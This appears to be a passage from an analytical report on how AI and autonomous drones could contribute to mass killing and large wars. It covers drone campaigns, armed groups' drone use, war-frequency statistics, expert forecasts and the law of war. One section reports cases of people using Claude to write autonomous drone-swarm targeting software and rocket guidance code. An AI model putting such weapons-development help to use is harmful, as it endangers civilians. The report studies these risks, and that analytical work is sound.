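At the 2024 level, a few dozen pilots could have done all of it, even allowing for days off, and an army of hundreds of thousands can find that many. It could probably find the pilots for the second row too, if it considered the killing important enough. Pilots become a constraint only in the third row, where the attackers would also need up to 330,000 drones a month. At about $1,000 each, the drones would cost up to $330 million a month, and the army would have to divert them from the fighting.

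Autonomy could increase deaths further by making drones resistant to jamming. Suppose defences were stopping three out of four drones, the governor's count included the drones they stopped, and autonomous drones all got through. Deaths would rise fourfold, from seven to 28 in 30 days. If there were also ten times as many attacks, deaths would reach 280 in 30 days, and the campaign would pass the threshold for a mass killing in under four months. This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines would be as good as the pilots at finding people and that residents would leave their homes as often as before. A campaign of this kind could not kill ten million people.

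Machines would also not remove much reluctance to kill, because there is little sign of any in the videos. As in Rwanda, the organisers seem to have found enough willing people. Autonomy would make more difference to an army whose pilots refused to kill, or to one with no trained pilots.

The larger change in Kherson might be the loss of evidence. The Commission could establish intent because pilots watched their victims through a camera and somebody posted the recordings. A drone with no link to its users sends back no video, and Small Wars Journal points out that the lack of operator logs and footage would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny. An army could blame each pedestrian's death on a software error. Investigators would then have to infer the attackers' intent from the area they had set and the kinds of target in the code. They could do this only if enough of a drone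 survived the explosion and they could read its code, as they could in Zaporizhzhia.

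## Drone attacks by armed groups and covert attackers

The Russian army could send thousands of drones over the Dnipro because it had factories, suppliers and trained pilots. Armed groups without a regular army have to buy drones, build them or get them from a foreign government. Many have obtained drones, but most have killed far fewer people with them than similar groups have killed with rifles and truck bombs.

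The best count of armed groups that attack with drones comes from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records violent events worldwide. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that had attacked with drones in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The total covers insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, including groups that used a drone only once. Myanmar's resistance groups are among the heaviest users, with more than 2,100 strikes since December 2021 by ACLED's count.

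### Islamic State, the attacks in Syria and the Houthis

Islamic State was the first group to use armed drones on a large scale. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters brought down one of its drones near Mosul, and it exploded, killing two of them. By early 2017 the group was dropping small bombs on Iraqi troops from hobby drones bought on the open market. The head of US Special Operations Command later recalled a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. There is no reliable total for deaths caused by the group's drones, but reports suggest dozens. The Associated Press estimated that the whole battle for Mosul killed 9,000 to 11,000 civilians.

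In the Syrian attack that Kallenborn cited, 13 home-made drones flew at Russia's air base at Khmeimim and its naval base at Tartus in January 2018. Russia said it stopped all of them and nobody died. It suspected that the builders had foreign help. No group has credibly claimed the attack. Less than a week earlier, a mortar attack on Khmeimim had killed two Russian servicemen.

Later attacks killed many more people. On 5 October 2023, drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, also in Syria. The health minister counted 89 dead, including 31 women and five children, and other counts exceeded 120. The government blamed rebels, though none claimed responsibility. In August 2024, drones and shells killed Rohingya families trying to flee Myanmar across the Naf river. Witnesses' estimates of the dead ranged from dozens to about 200. Survivors blamed the Arakan Army, an ethnic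 armed group, which denied it. The attack may be the closest an insurgent group has come to a massacre by drone, but nobody has separated the deaths caused by drones from those caused by shells.

The Houthis, who rule much of northern Yemen, have better weapons than almost any other armed group because Iran supplies designs, parts and training. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* describes how they attacked Abu Dhabi with both drones and ballistic missiles on 17 January 2022. The attack killed three people. A Houthi drone killed one person in Tel Aviv in July 2024. The Houthis also claimed the 2019 attack that briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil output and killed nobody, though the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. By contrast, a Saudi-led air strike on a funeral in Sanaa in 2016 killed about 140 people.

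### Cartels, insurgents and the Haitian police

Better figures exist for the Americas. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) documents 221 attacks by cartels and other criminal groups in Mexico, mostly with small commercial drones. Only 27 of the attacks killed anyone, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the findings. The table compares the attacks in Mexico with those in Colombia and with a government campaign in Haiti.

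| Who used the drones | Period | Attacks | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican criminal groups | 2021 to 2025 | 221 | 77 |
| Colombian armed groups | 2025 | more than 350 | 15 |
| Haitian security forces | March 2025 to January 2026 | 141 operations | at least 1,243 |

Mexico had roughly 30,000 murders a year for most of that period, so drones accounted for only about one murder in 2,000, even though civilians were among the cartels' most frequent targets, along with community defence forces and rival groups.

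The Colombian row comes from Diálogo Américas' *The Rise of Drones in the Fight Against Organized Crime*, which also reports 170 wounded. Counts of the attacks differ widely by source, but both of those reported by the Guardian rose steeply: ACLED recorded 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. Most of the attacks targeted police, soldiers and rival groups. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* cites an ACLED count of about 670 armed-drone events across the region since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and 21 August 2026.

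At 15 deaths a year, close to the average in both Mexico and Colombia, drone attacks would take about 65 years to kill 1,000 people. But eleven or twelve attacks as deadly as the one in Homs would kill as many.

In Haiti, the large death toll comes from drones that the security forces use against gangs, with help from an American private military company. The gang leader Jimmy Chérizier has threatened to use explosive drones against the authorities, according to FIU. Amaya cites Human Rights Watch for the death toll, which includes 43 adults who reportedly belonged to no criminal group and 17 children. Whether this was a mass killing depends on whether suspected gang members count as civilians. Arguably they should, because police may normally kill a suspect only to protect someone's life. Either way, a poor government with foreign help killed about 16 times as many people with drones in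 eleven months as Mexico's criminal groups did in five years.

### Insurgents in the Sahel

In September 2023 fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, dropped two bombs from a drone on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to unpublished ACLED data reported in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), an allied separatist group, bring the total to 235 across four countries. Experts told the reporters that the groups buy commercial drones, smuggle them in and refit them.

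The FLA's spokesman said that Ukrainians trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and that the group first used one-way attack drones about ten months later, against Malian and Russian forces. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), an armed group without state backing that operates mainly in Nigeria, makes drones in its own workshops, according to a think tank cited in ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026). The think tank describes production "on a commercial scale", but the conflict monitor ACLED has counted only 15 drone attacks by the group since 2024. The group may be stockpiling drones, using most of them for scouting, or making fewer than informants claimed.

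JNIM carried out its worst massacre so far with guns. In August 2024, its fighters shot people who were digging a defensive trench at Barsalogho, in Burkina Faso. Estimates of the death toll range from about 130 to 600. ACLED notes that JNIM still relies for large attacks on squads that arrive on motorcycles and in vehicles.

### Attacks from inside an enemy's territory

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones launched from inside Russia to attack several Russian airbases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, including bombers that Russia no longer makes. Russia reported no deaths.

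The operation relied mainly on people. President Zelensky said it used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, after more than 18 months of preparation. According to the security service, AI could take over on some drones if they lost their signal. The attack shows that a state can strike from deep inside an enemy's country, but it is poor evidence that a handful of people with autonomous weapons could do the same. Twelve days later, Israel also used drones launched from inside Iran when it began its bombing campaign there.

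The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces, yet Russia answered with conventional weapons. This counts a little against the fear that drones near nuclear forces will set off a nuclear war. But Russia's missiles and submarines were untouched, so its leaders had no reason to think they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

If the aim had been to kill civilians, 117 drones would have been far too few for a mass killing unless they hit crowds. They would have killed about six people at the worked example's rate of one death per 20 weapons, and only 117 if each drone had killed one person.

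Ukraine claimed the attack at once. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report that in November 2026, two days after Ukrainian maritime drones sank a Russian warship in a Libyan port, Ukraine's foreign minister publicly defended that attack too. States often want credit for hitting a military target, but they would have much more reason to hide a massacre. Smaller attacks have already gone unclaimed. The Watch's *Drug cartels' drone operations grow more sophisticated* describes one, an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister with drones on 7 November 2021.

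### What general-purpose AI does for a group's skills

Armed groups lack a security service's engineers but may be able to use AI instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a team in Russia that used the company's model Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The developers wanted the drones to select and attack targets, including people, without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers with university ties rather than a state body, though they claimed to have government funding.

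In another case in the same publication, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on a guided rocket. The group test-fired the rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

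In the weapons-development cases, the users already understood their hardware and had access to it. The cases are therefore good evidence that AI can speed up the work of knowledgeable users, but much weaker evidence that it can turn ordinary fighters into weapons engineers. Outsiders also cannot check most of Anthropic's account, because only the company can see the conversations. It has some incentive to show that its monitoring works, but also an incentive not to make its product look dangerous.

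AI models are getting better at developing software for drones and missiles. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said models a year earlier would not have been as good at improving it, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the strongest models wrote working flight software for the easier tasks in a simulator but mostly failed at the hardest ones. The company concludes that AI is removing a shortage of expertise, but materials and manufacturing will remain an important limit for now. Anthropic did not measure how much a real group would gain from using the models.

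*Project Pilot*, a test by Anthropic and Andon Labs with a real drone, split the job of finding and following a person through an office into five parts. In its best runs, the leading AI model did at least as well as software that people had written with AI's help on four of the parts, but on average it did so on only three. When it had to do the whole job, it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The models' average performance trailed their best by about six months, so today's unreliability may not last.

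Banning accounts also won't stop groups that run models on their own computers. An analyst quoted in Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* says that insurgents in the Sahel already use offline AI tools, partly to produce training material. This is one person's account, but using AI offline in this way is not technically difficult.

Better software would probably not have led to many more attacks by JNIM so far. Its 187 attacks work out at about five a month, which a few pilots could handle even if each attack involved several drones. The FLA's course took 30 days, so if pilots or programmers were the main shortage, these groups could train more of them fairly quickly. AI would matter more to a group that wanted to go beyond commercial drones, or to keep using them where an army jams the signals.

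### Why the death tolls have stayed low

Supply is one reason. A group can easily buy a few dozen commercial drones, but each carries little, so the group would have to smuggle, refit and arm hundreds to do about as much damage as a large truck bomb. The drones also fail often, as JNIM's first two bombs and the attack on the Russian bases illustrate. An army can tolerate such failures because it has thousands of drones.

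Groups with a foreign sponsor can get better drones, but the sponsor may not want a massacre traced back to it. The trainers who reportedly helped the FLA wanted to hurt Russian forces, and killing villagers would not have served that aim. But this restraint is unreliable. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites an ACLED finding that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the RSF, which Sudanese officials blame for the attack on the kindergarten in Kalogi. ISWAP has no sponsor to restrain it or send it better weapons.

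The strongest reason is probably that groups that want to kill many civilians have easier ways to do it. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks in the first 11 months of 2025, and emphasized executions, shelling and ethnic violence when describing the group's methods. Drones from all sides killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan that year, including combatants. The next table compares the attack in Homs with some well-known attacks by other means.

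| Attack | Main weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo underground, 1995 | Nerve agent | 14 |
| Homs, 2023 | Drones | At least 89 |
| Mogadishu, 2017 | Truck bomb | 587 |
| Israel, 7 October 2023 | Guns | About 1,200 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked airliners | 2,977 |

About 800 of the dead in Israel were civilians, so only the attacks of 11 September clearly passed 1,000 civilian deaths. Those attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the American commission that investigated them. At the worked example's $20,000 per death, killing as many people with autonomous drones would cost about $60 million, more than a hundred times as much. But airlines and governments have since made hijackings much harder. If cheaper methods keep getting harder, some groups may turn to drones despite the higher cost.

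Groups don't always choose the easiest weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and hundreds of millions of dollars, spent years on chemical weapons but never produced nerve agent in the quantity or quality it wanted. Its attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands of people and killed 14, and an earlier attack in Matsumoto killed eight.

Aum's failure shows that money and expertise aren't always enough. But the comparison probably makes drones look harder to use than they are, because a group can buy a working drone, whereas Aum had to make its weapon from scratch. Aum's case also shows that a group may pursue an exotic weapon because its leaders are fascinated by it, and knowing that guns could kill people more cheaply wouldn't have deterred Aum.

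The low tolls are also weaker evidence of what drones can do than they seem, because most of these groups mainly wanted to beat an army, hold a drug route or frighten a village into leaving, rather than kill as many civilians as possible.

### Which of these limits autonomy would relax

Autonomous drones need fewer pilots and are harder to jam. If they tripled the number of attacks in Mexico or Colombia and doubled the deaths per attack, the time needed to kill 1,000 people would fall from 65 years to about 11. That would be a serious increase in violence, but well short of a mass killing in one campaign. Groups probably couldn't triple their attacks without a better supply of drones and explosives. If Choussat is right that killing civilians takes less sophisticated software than fighting soldiers does, groups may have the software they need before they have enough drones and explosives.

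Autonomy could help covert attackers more, because it would let them involve fewer people in the plot. If each person had a 3% chance of leaking it, the figure used earlier for a coup, the chance that everyone kept quiet would be about 3% with 117 pilots and 74% with ten people. Ukraine's real odds were presumably much better, because a security service can vet its pilots and tell them very little until the last moment. Autonomous drones would spare a terrorist group from having to recruit 117 pilots in secret, which it would find hard to do.

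## War statistics and expert forecasts

None of the attacks and bombing campaigns described so far killed close to 10 million people, but a few wars between states have killed more than that. Historical records give a rough idea of how often such wars happen. They can't yet show whether AI weapons are changing that rate, so we mostly have to rely on studies of older drones and on expert opinion.

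### How often very large wars happen

Most wars kill far fewer people than the largest ones. Correlates of War, the standard dataset on wars between states, lists 95 of them from 1823 to 2003. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the median as 7,900 battle deaths, a count that leaves out most civilians. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths, about 2,100 times the median.

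Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, shows that the sizes of the larger wars fit a power law:

share of wars with at least x battle deaths ∝ x^(−0.53)

On this power-law curve, wars that are ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare, so a few enormous wars account for most of the dead. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people at random would probably not find any of the giants.

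Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one every 161 years. But the threshold for a global catastrophe also counts civilian deaths. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) includes them. It covers 565 events since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, mostly wars but also mass killing by the bloodiest dictatorships. Events that killed at least 10 million people came 133 years apart on average, which is a chance of about 0.75% a year.

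Rescaling each event to today's population shortens the average gap between events to 52 years, or 1.9% a year. A first-century war that killed 270,000 people then counts as a 10-million-death event, because it killed the same share of humanity as 10 million deaths would today. Neither figure is quite right for the present. The unscaled figure includes many centuries in which hardly any state could have killed 10 million people, and the rescaled figure assumes that wars grow in proportion to the world's population. A rate of 1% a year lies between them and is good enough for rough estimates.

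This rate covers all such events, however they began, so it isn't an estimate of misuse. It also comes from a record with no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

The base rate would be too high if the world has become more peaceful. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that it has, and that the decades without a world war since 1945 are part of a long decline in violence. The political scientist John Mueller is also on this side of the debate, while John Gray and Michael Mann think that war has changed its form without declining. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, discusses both views and agrees with Gray and Mann.

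Clauset used simulations to test whether the relative peace after 1940 reflects a real change in the risk of large wars. A quarter of the 95 wars in the data each killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Wars of that size began about every 6 years from 1823 to 1939, but only about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset shuffled the sizes of the wars at random, which kept the underlying risk constant, and 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The peace would have to last roughly another century to be convincing evidence of a real change.

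This doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. A test that needs another century of data to detect a decline will usually miss one that has already happened, and Clauset accepts that a modest change is possible. Cirillo and Taleb likewise say that their data neither support nor contradict a structural change. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller concluded that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that the wars they started were as likely as before to become enormous. Other researchers have found a downward trend, according to *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which also calls the idea of a long peace somewhat Eurocentric.

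Part of the disagreement is about how to measure war deaths. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population, which makes sense for estimating one person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that this assumes people contribute equally to violence wherever they live, so that a larger population in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. A threshold of 10 million deaths is an absolute number, and the evidence for a decline in absolute deaths is weaker than for a decline in deaths per capita.

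Clauset, Walter and colleagues also studied how wars grow so large, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but very large wars between states did not. This gives some support to the earlier point that making wars harder to stop could matter more than starting extra ones. However, the evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts.

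*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946, and reports that international conflicts rose from four to eight. It puts deaths at more than 255,000, while DW (2026) gives 245,000 and calls 2025 the third-deadliest year since the Cold War. *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026) reports 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence (deliberate attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups). That is more than five times the 2024 figure and the highest since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide.

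Armed drones spread quickly over the same period, but so did other possible causes of war. Rustad attributes the high death toll mainly to Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, including the massacre in El Fasher. A power law would also produce a very bad year now and then.

### Whether countries with armed drones fight more

Countries that expect to fight are more likely to buy armed drones, so comparing countries that have them with countries that don't gives a badly misleading picture of the drones' effect.

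Suppose 20 of 100 countries have dangerous neighbours and a 10% chance of war each year, while the other 80 have a 1% chance. Ten of the threatened countries buy drones, and so do four of the safe ones. Even if drones have no effect on the chance of war, it will average 7.4% a year for the 14 owners and 2.0% for the other 86. If drones made war a fifth less likely, the owners would still fight nearly three times as often as the rest.

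Countries that acquire armed drones differ from those that don't. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, studied which countries sought and obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Both the type of government and security threats such as terrorism mattered. Until 2010 democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to seek armed drones, but after that non-democracies were significantly more likely to. In CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Fuhrmann attributes this to drones giving leaders more centralised control over force, which appeals to rulers who distrust their own armies. If those rulers later turn out to be more repressive than others, the drones may be a symptom of that repressiveness rather than its cause.

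Comparing each country with itself before and after it gets drones controls for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, but not for the possibility that a country bought the drones because it was planning a war. Azerbaijan acquired Turkish armed drones in 2020 and went to war with Armenia that September. The drones helped it win and may have made its leaders bolder, but the leaders could also have bought them to prepare for a war they had already decided on.

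*Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive*, the most ambitious statistical study, covers all eighteen countries that had armed drones. Most earlier research had looked only at short-term effects of the American campaign in Pakistan. In the study's main analysis, acquiring armed drones led to about six fewer terrorist attacks a year (a 35% drop) and 31 fewer deaths (a 75% drop), according to a summary by the MIT Center for International Studies. The researchers are more confident that terrorism fell than about how much, because the estimates varied with their modelling choices.

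Selection effects could make this benefit look larger than it is. A government may buy drones after an unusually bad year of attacks, and attacks would probably fall over the next few years even without the drones. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that armed drones simply produce more violence.

It doesn't cover wars between states or civilians killed by drone strikes, and it doesn't measure how long wars last. The public evidence on civilian deaths consists mostly of comparisons like the one in Somalia, where the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time as the software. For wars between states, Horowitz, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps argued in 2016 that the technical limits of drones made them unlikely to have much effect, as Disanto (2016) reported. They also thought that drones could make disputed borders safer by letting each side watch the other. They were judging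 the drones of the time, and the war in Ukraine has since made their point about technical limits out of date.

### What AI researchers worry about

Most surveys of AI researchers predate 2025 and measure worry rather than estimates of probability. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, according to America's New Majority Project's *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*. The same share worried about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

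For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in mid-2024 to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most, and 3,718 answered. Malicious use was the most common answer, but it made up only 10.6% of responses. Concentration of power made up 3.9% and existential risk 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

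The two results are compatible, since someone can be extremely concerned about dictators and still worry more about jobs. Neither survey is strong evidence about AI weapons. Researchers who know how to train a neural network don't necessarily know how generals or dictators behave, and only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed their survey.

### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

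Two newer surveys collected probability estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the risks they knew about, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The table gives the experts' average estimates from the first survey and their median estimates from the second.

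| Event | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | 21%, or 12% with cost-effective precautions |
| Harm from AI centralising power by 2030 | The same | 18%, or 11% with precautions |
| AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | More than 10% of the world's people die within five years | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |

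The 21% figure is weak evidence about AI weapons in particular, because the category includes malware and biological weapons as well as autonomous ones. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. People asked about a long list of dangers may be reluctant to give any of them a very low probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

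The threshold in the last row is about 800 million deaths, 80 times the number that defines a global catastrophe here. The third row's threshold is too low, because one strike on a crowded building could meet it. The forecasters named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a likely cause of such an event, behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives no separate probability for them. On rule by force, its experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly, though this could happen without anyone using an armed machine.

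Neither these forecasts nor older ones isolate AI weapons. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the risks from war and from AI separately and said it was unsure which category a war caused by AI belonged in. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability* came closer by asking 30 experts how twelve technologies might affect arms races, crises and humanitarian principles up to 2040. On average, the experts expected negative effects, but they scored these effects and did not forecast deaths.

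### Forecasts of major war

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Atlantic Council think tank's survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected another world war within ten years, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. If 40% of respondents think a world war is slightly more likely than not and the rest put the chance at 5%, the average probability is only about 23%. The sample also leaned heavily towards older men, and about half of the respondents were American.

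Forecasters who are scored on their probabilities tend to be less worried than strategists. In December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to about 18% over ten years. The risk may rise as China's forces grow, but it would have to rise a lot to justify the strategists' view. The initiative's consensus for a Russian invasion of each Baltic state before April 2027 was 2% or 3%.

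A war over Taiwan or the Baltic states could kill far fewer than 10 million people, and these forecasts don't separate the part of the risk that comes from AI weapons. Estimating that part would require asking forecasters for the chance of a very large war both with the weapons and in an imagined world without them, and nobody could check the second forecast against a real outcome.

### Why a modest effect would be hard to detect

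Suppose the chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people is 1% a year, and AI weapons raise it to 1.5%. The chance of at least one such war in 30 years is then

- 1 − 0.99^30 = 26% without the increase
- 1 − 0.985^30 = 36% with it.

Half a percentage point of annual probability, multiplied by 10 million deaths, comes to 50,000 expected deaths a year. That is about two-thirds of the deaths that the Uppsala programme attributed to one-sided violence in 2025, the worst year for such violence in three decades. If the war were as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 73 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, the expected toll would be 365,000 a year.

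We would almost certainly not notice the change in rate. The chance of seeing no such war in 30 years is 74% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one, so three decades without one would be only slight evidence that the rate hadn't risen. One very large war wouldn't show that it had, because such a war could easily have happened at the old rate.

Smaller wars are more frequent, so they provide more data. The next table shows roughly how long it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in the rate at which wars start, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that wars start independently and that researchers know the old rate exactly.

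| Type of war | Old rate | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any war between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths | One every 1.9 years | 55 |
| At least 26,625 battle deaths | One every 12.8 years | 370 |
| At least 10 million deaths | One every 100 years | 2,900 |

Even 55 years is optimistic, because alliances, governments and nuclear arsenals would also change in that time, and researchers would have to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the weapons. Armies have used AI weapons on a large scale for only a few years.

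Counting minor incidents could provide an answer much sooner. If states had 50 armed clashes a year involving uncrewed aircraft or boats, a 50% increase would show up in about seven months. But more clashes could mean more wars, or hardly any more if governments tolerate the loss of a machine, as Lin-Greenberg's officers did. Researchers would also need to record how each clash ended and whether a person or a machine fired first, which armies usually keep secret.

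## How far law, companies and defences have limited misuse

Measuring how much AI weapons add to the risk of war may take decades of data, so governments have to choose limits before they have that evidence. Many limits already exist, but most work best on people who are willing to obey them. A commander planning a massacre won't obey willingly, so a limit reduces misuse only if it makes the killing harder to carry out or makes punishment likely enough to deter someone involved.

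### What the law of war requires of an attacker

The three rules of the law of war that matter most are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or at soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Precautions include checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

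All three are harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because its users don't know exactly what it will hit or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is manageable for a warship, which remains a military target all day, but harder for people, whose legal status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft, and no target profile can distinguish between the two.

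The ICRC also argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse commanders from taking precautions. If a slower weapon would leave someone time to stop the strike, the law may require commanders to use it when feasible.

The commander who deliberately attacks the townspeople breaks the first rule, whatever the weapon. The other two rules mainly guide people who are attacking lawful targets.

### Proving what a commander intended

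SIPRI (2022), a Swedish peace research institute, explains that people can be guilty of war crimes if they use autonomous weapons intending to attack protected people, or knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive. This test is hard to apply when the user chooses only a kind of target and the machine selects the victim. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the three deaths at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had picked only a category of target.

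An AI weapon's choice of individual victims is a smaller obstacle to prosecuting a planned massacre than it may seem. Gunners who shell a market don't choose their victims individually either. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians, and in 2006 it raised his sentence to life. If a commander sets a weapon to attack people and draws its search area around a market, those settings are good evidence of intent, provided investigators can get them.

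Reckless commanders are harder to convict because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this requirement excludes someone who foresees a harmful result and merely accepts the risk, and the court declined to widen the rule in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Other law is stricter. The ICRC's commentary on the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in *War Torts*, counts recklessness as acting wilfully, so the same commander could be guilty under those rules but not under the Rome Statute.

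The case against the earlier commander with the loose match may depend on whether prosecutors charge a single attack or the whole series. About one target in five was a civilian, so the commander accepted a 20% risk of killing a civilian in each attack. Over ten attacks, the chance of killing at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8^10), and over twenty it is 99%. Someone who orders 5,000 attacks therefore knows that civilians will die, which is much closer to what the Rome Statute requires. The ICRC considers each strike on a target selected by the weapon to be a separate attack. This protects civilians by requiring every strike to be lawful, but a defence lawyer might use it to argue that no single attack was likely to kill a civilian.

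### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is enough point out that its rules apply to any weapon. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that under the law of war, the commander who authorises a weapon's use is accountable for it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that machines may not create a new gap in accountability, because a pilot who honestly mistakes a wedding for a military convoy usually isn't guilty of a war crime.

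*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller that the accountability gap arises because people have less control over the choice of target. If nobody intended or knew about the harm, it falls outside the definition of a war crime. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* accepts that current rules still bind states and individuals, but warns that it can be hard to trace who programmed, activated or authorised an attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

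Existing law plainly forbids a deliberate massacre, but enforcement is weak. The International Criminal Court has no police, and Russia, Israel and the United States are not members. Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson continued after UN investigators had called them crimes against humanity. Courts can also be very slow. The International Court of Justice, which judges states, found in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ruling came about nine years after the army's main campaign against them in 2017.

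### The Geneva decision of November 2026

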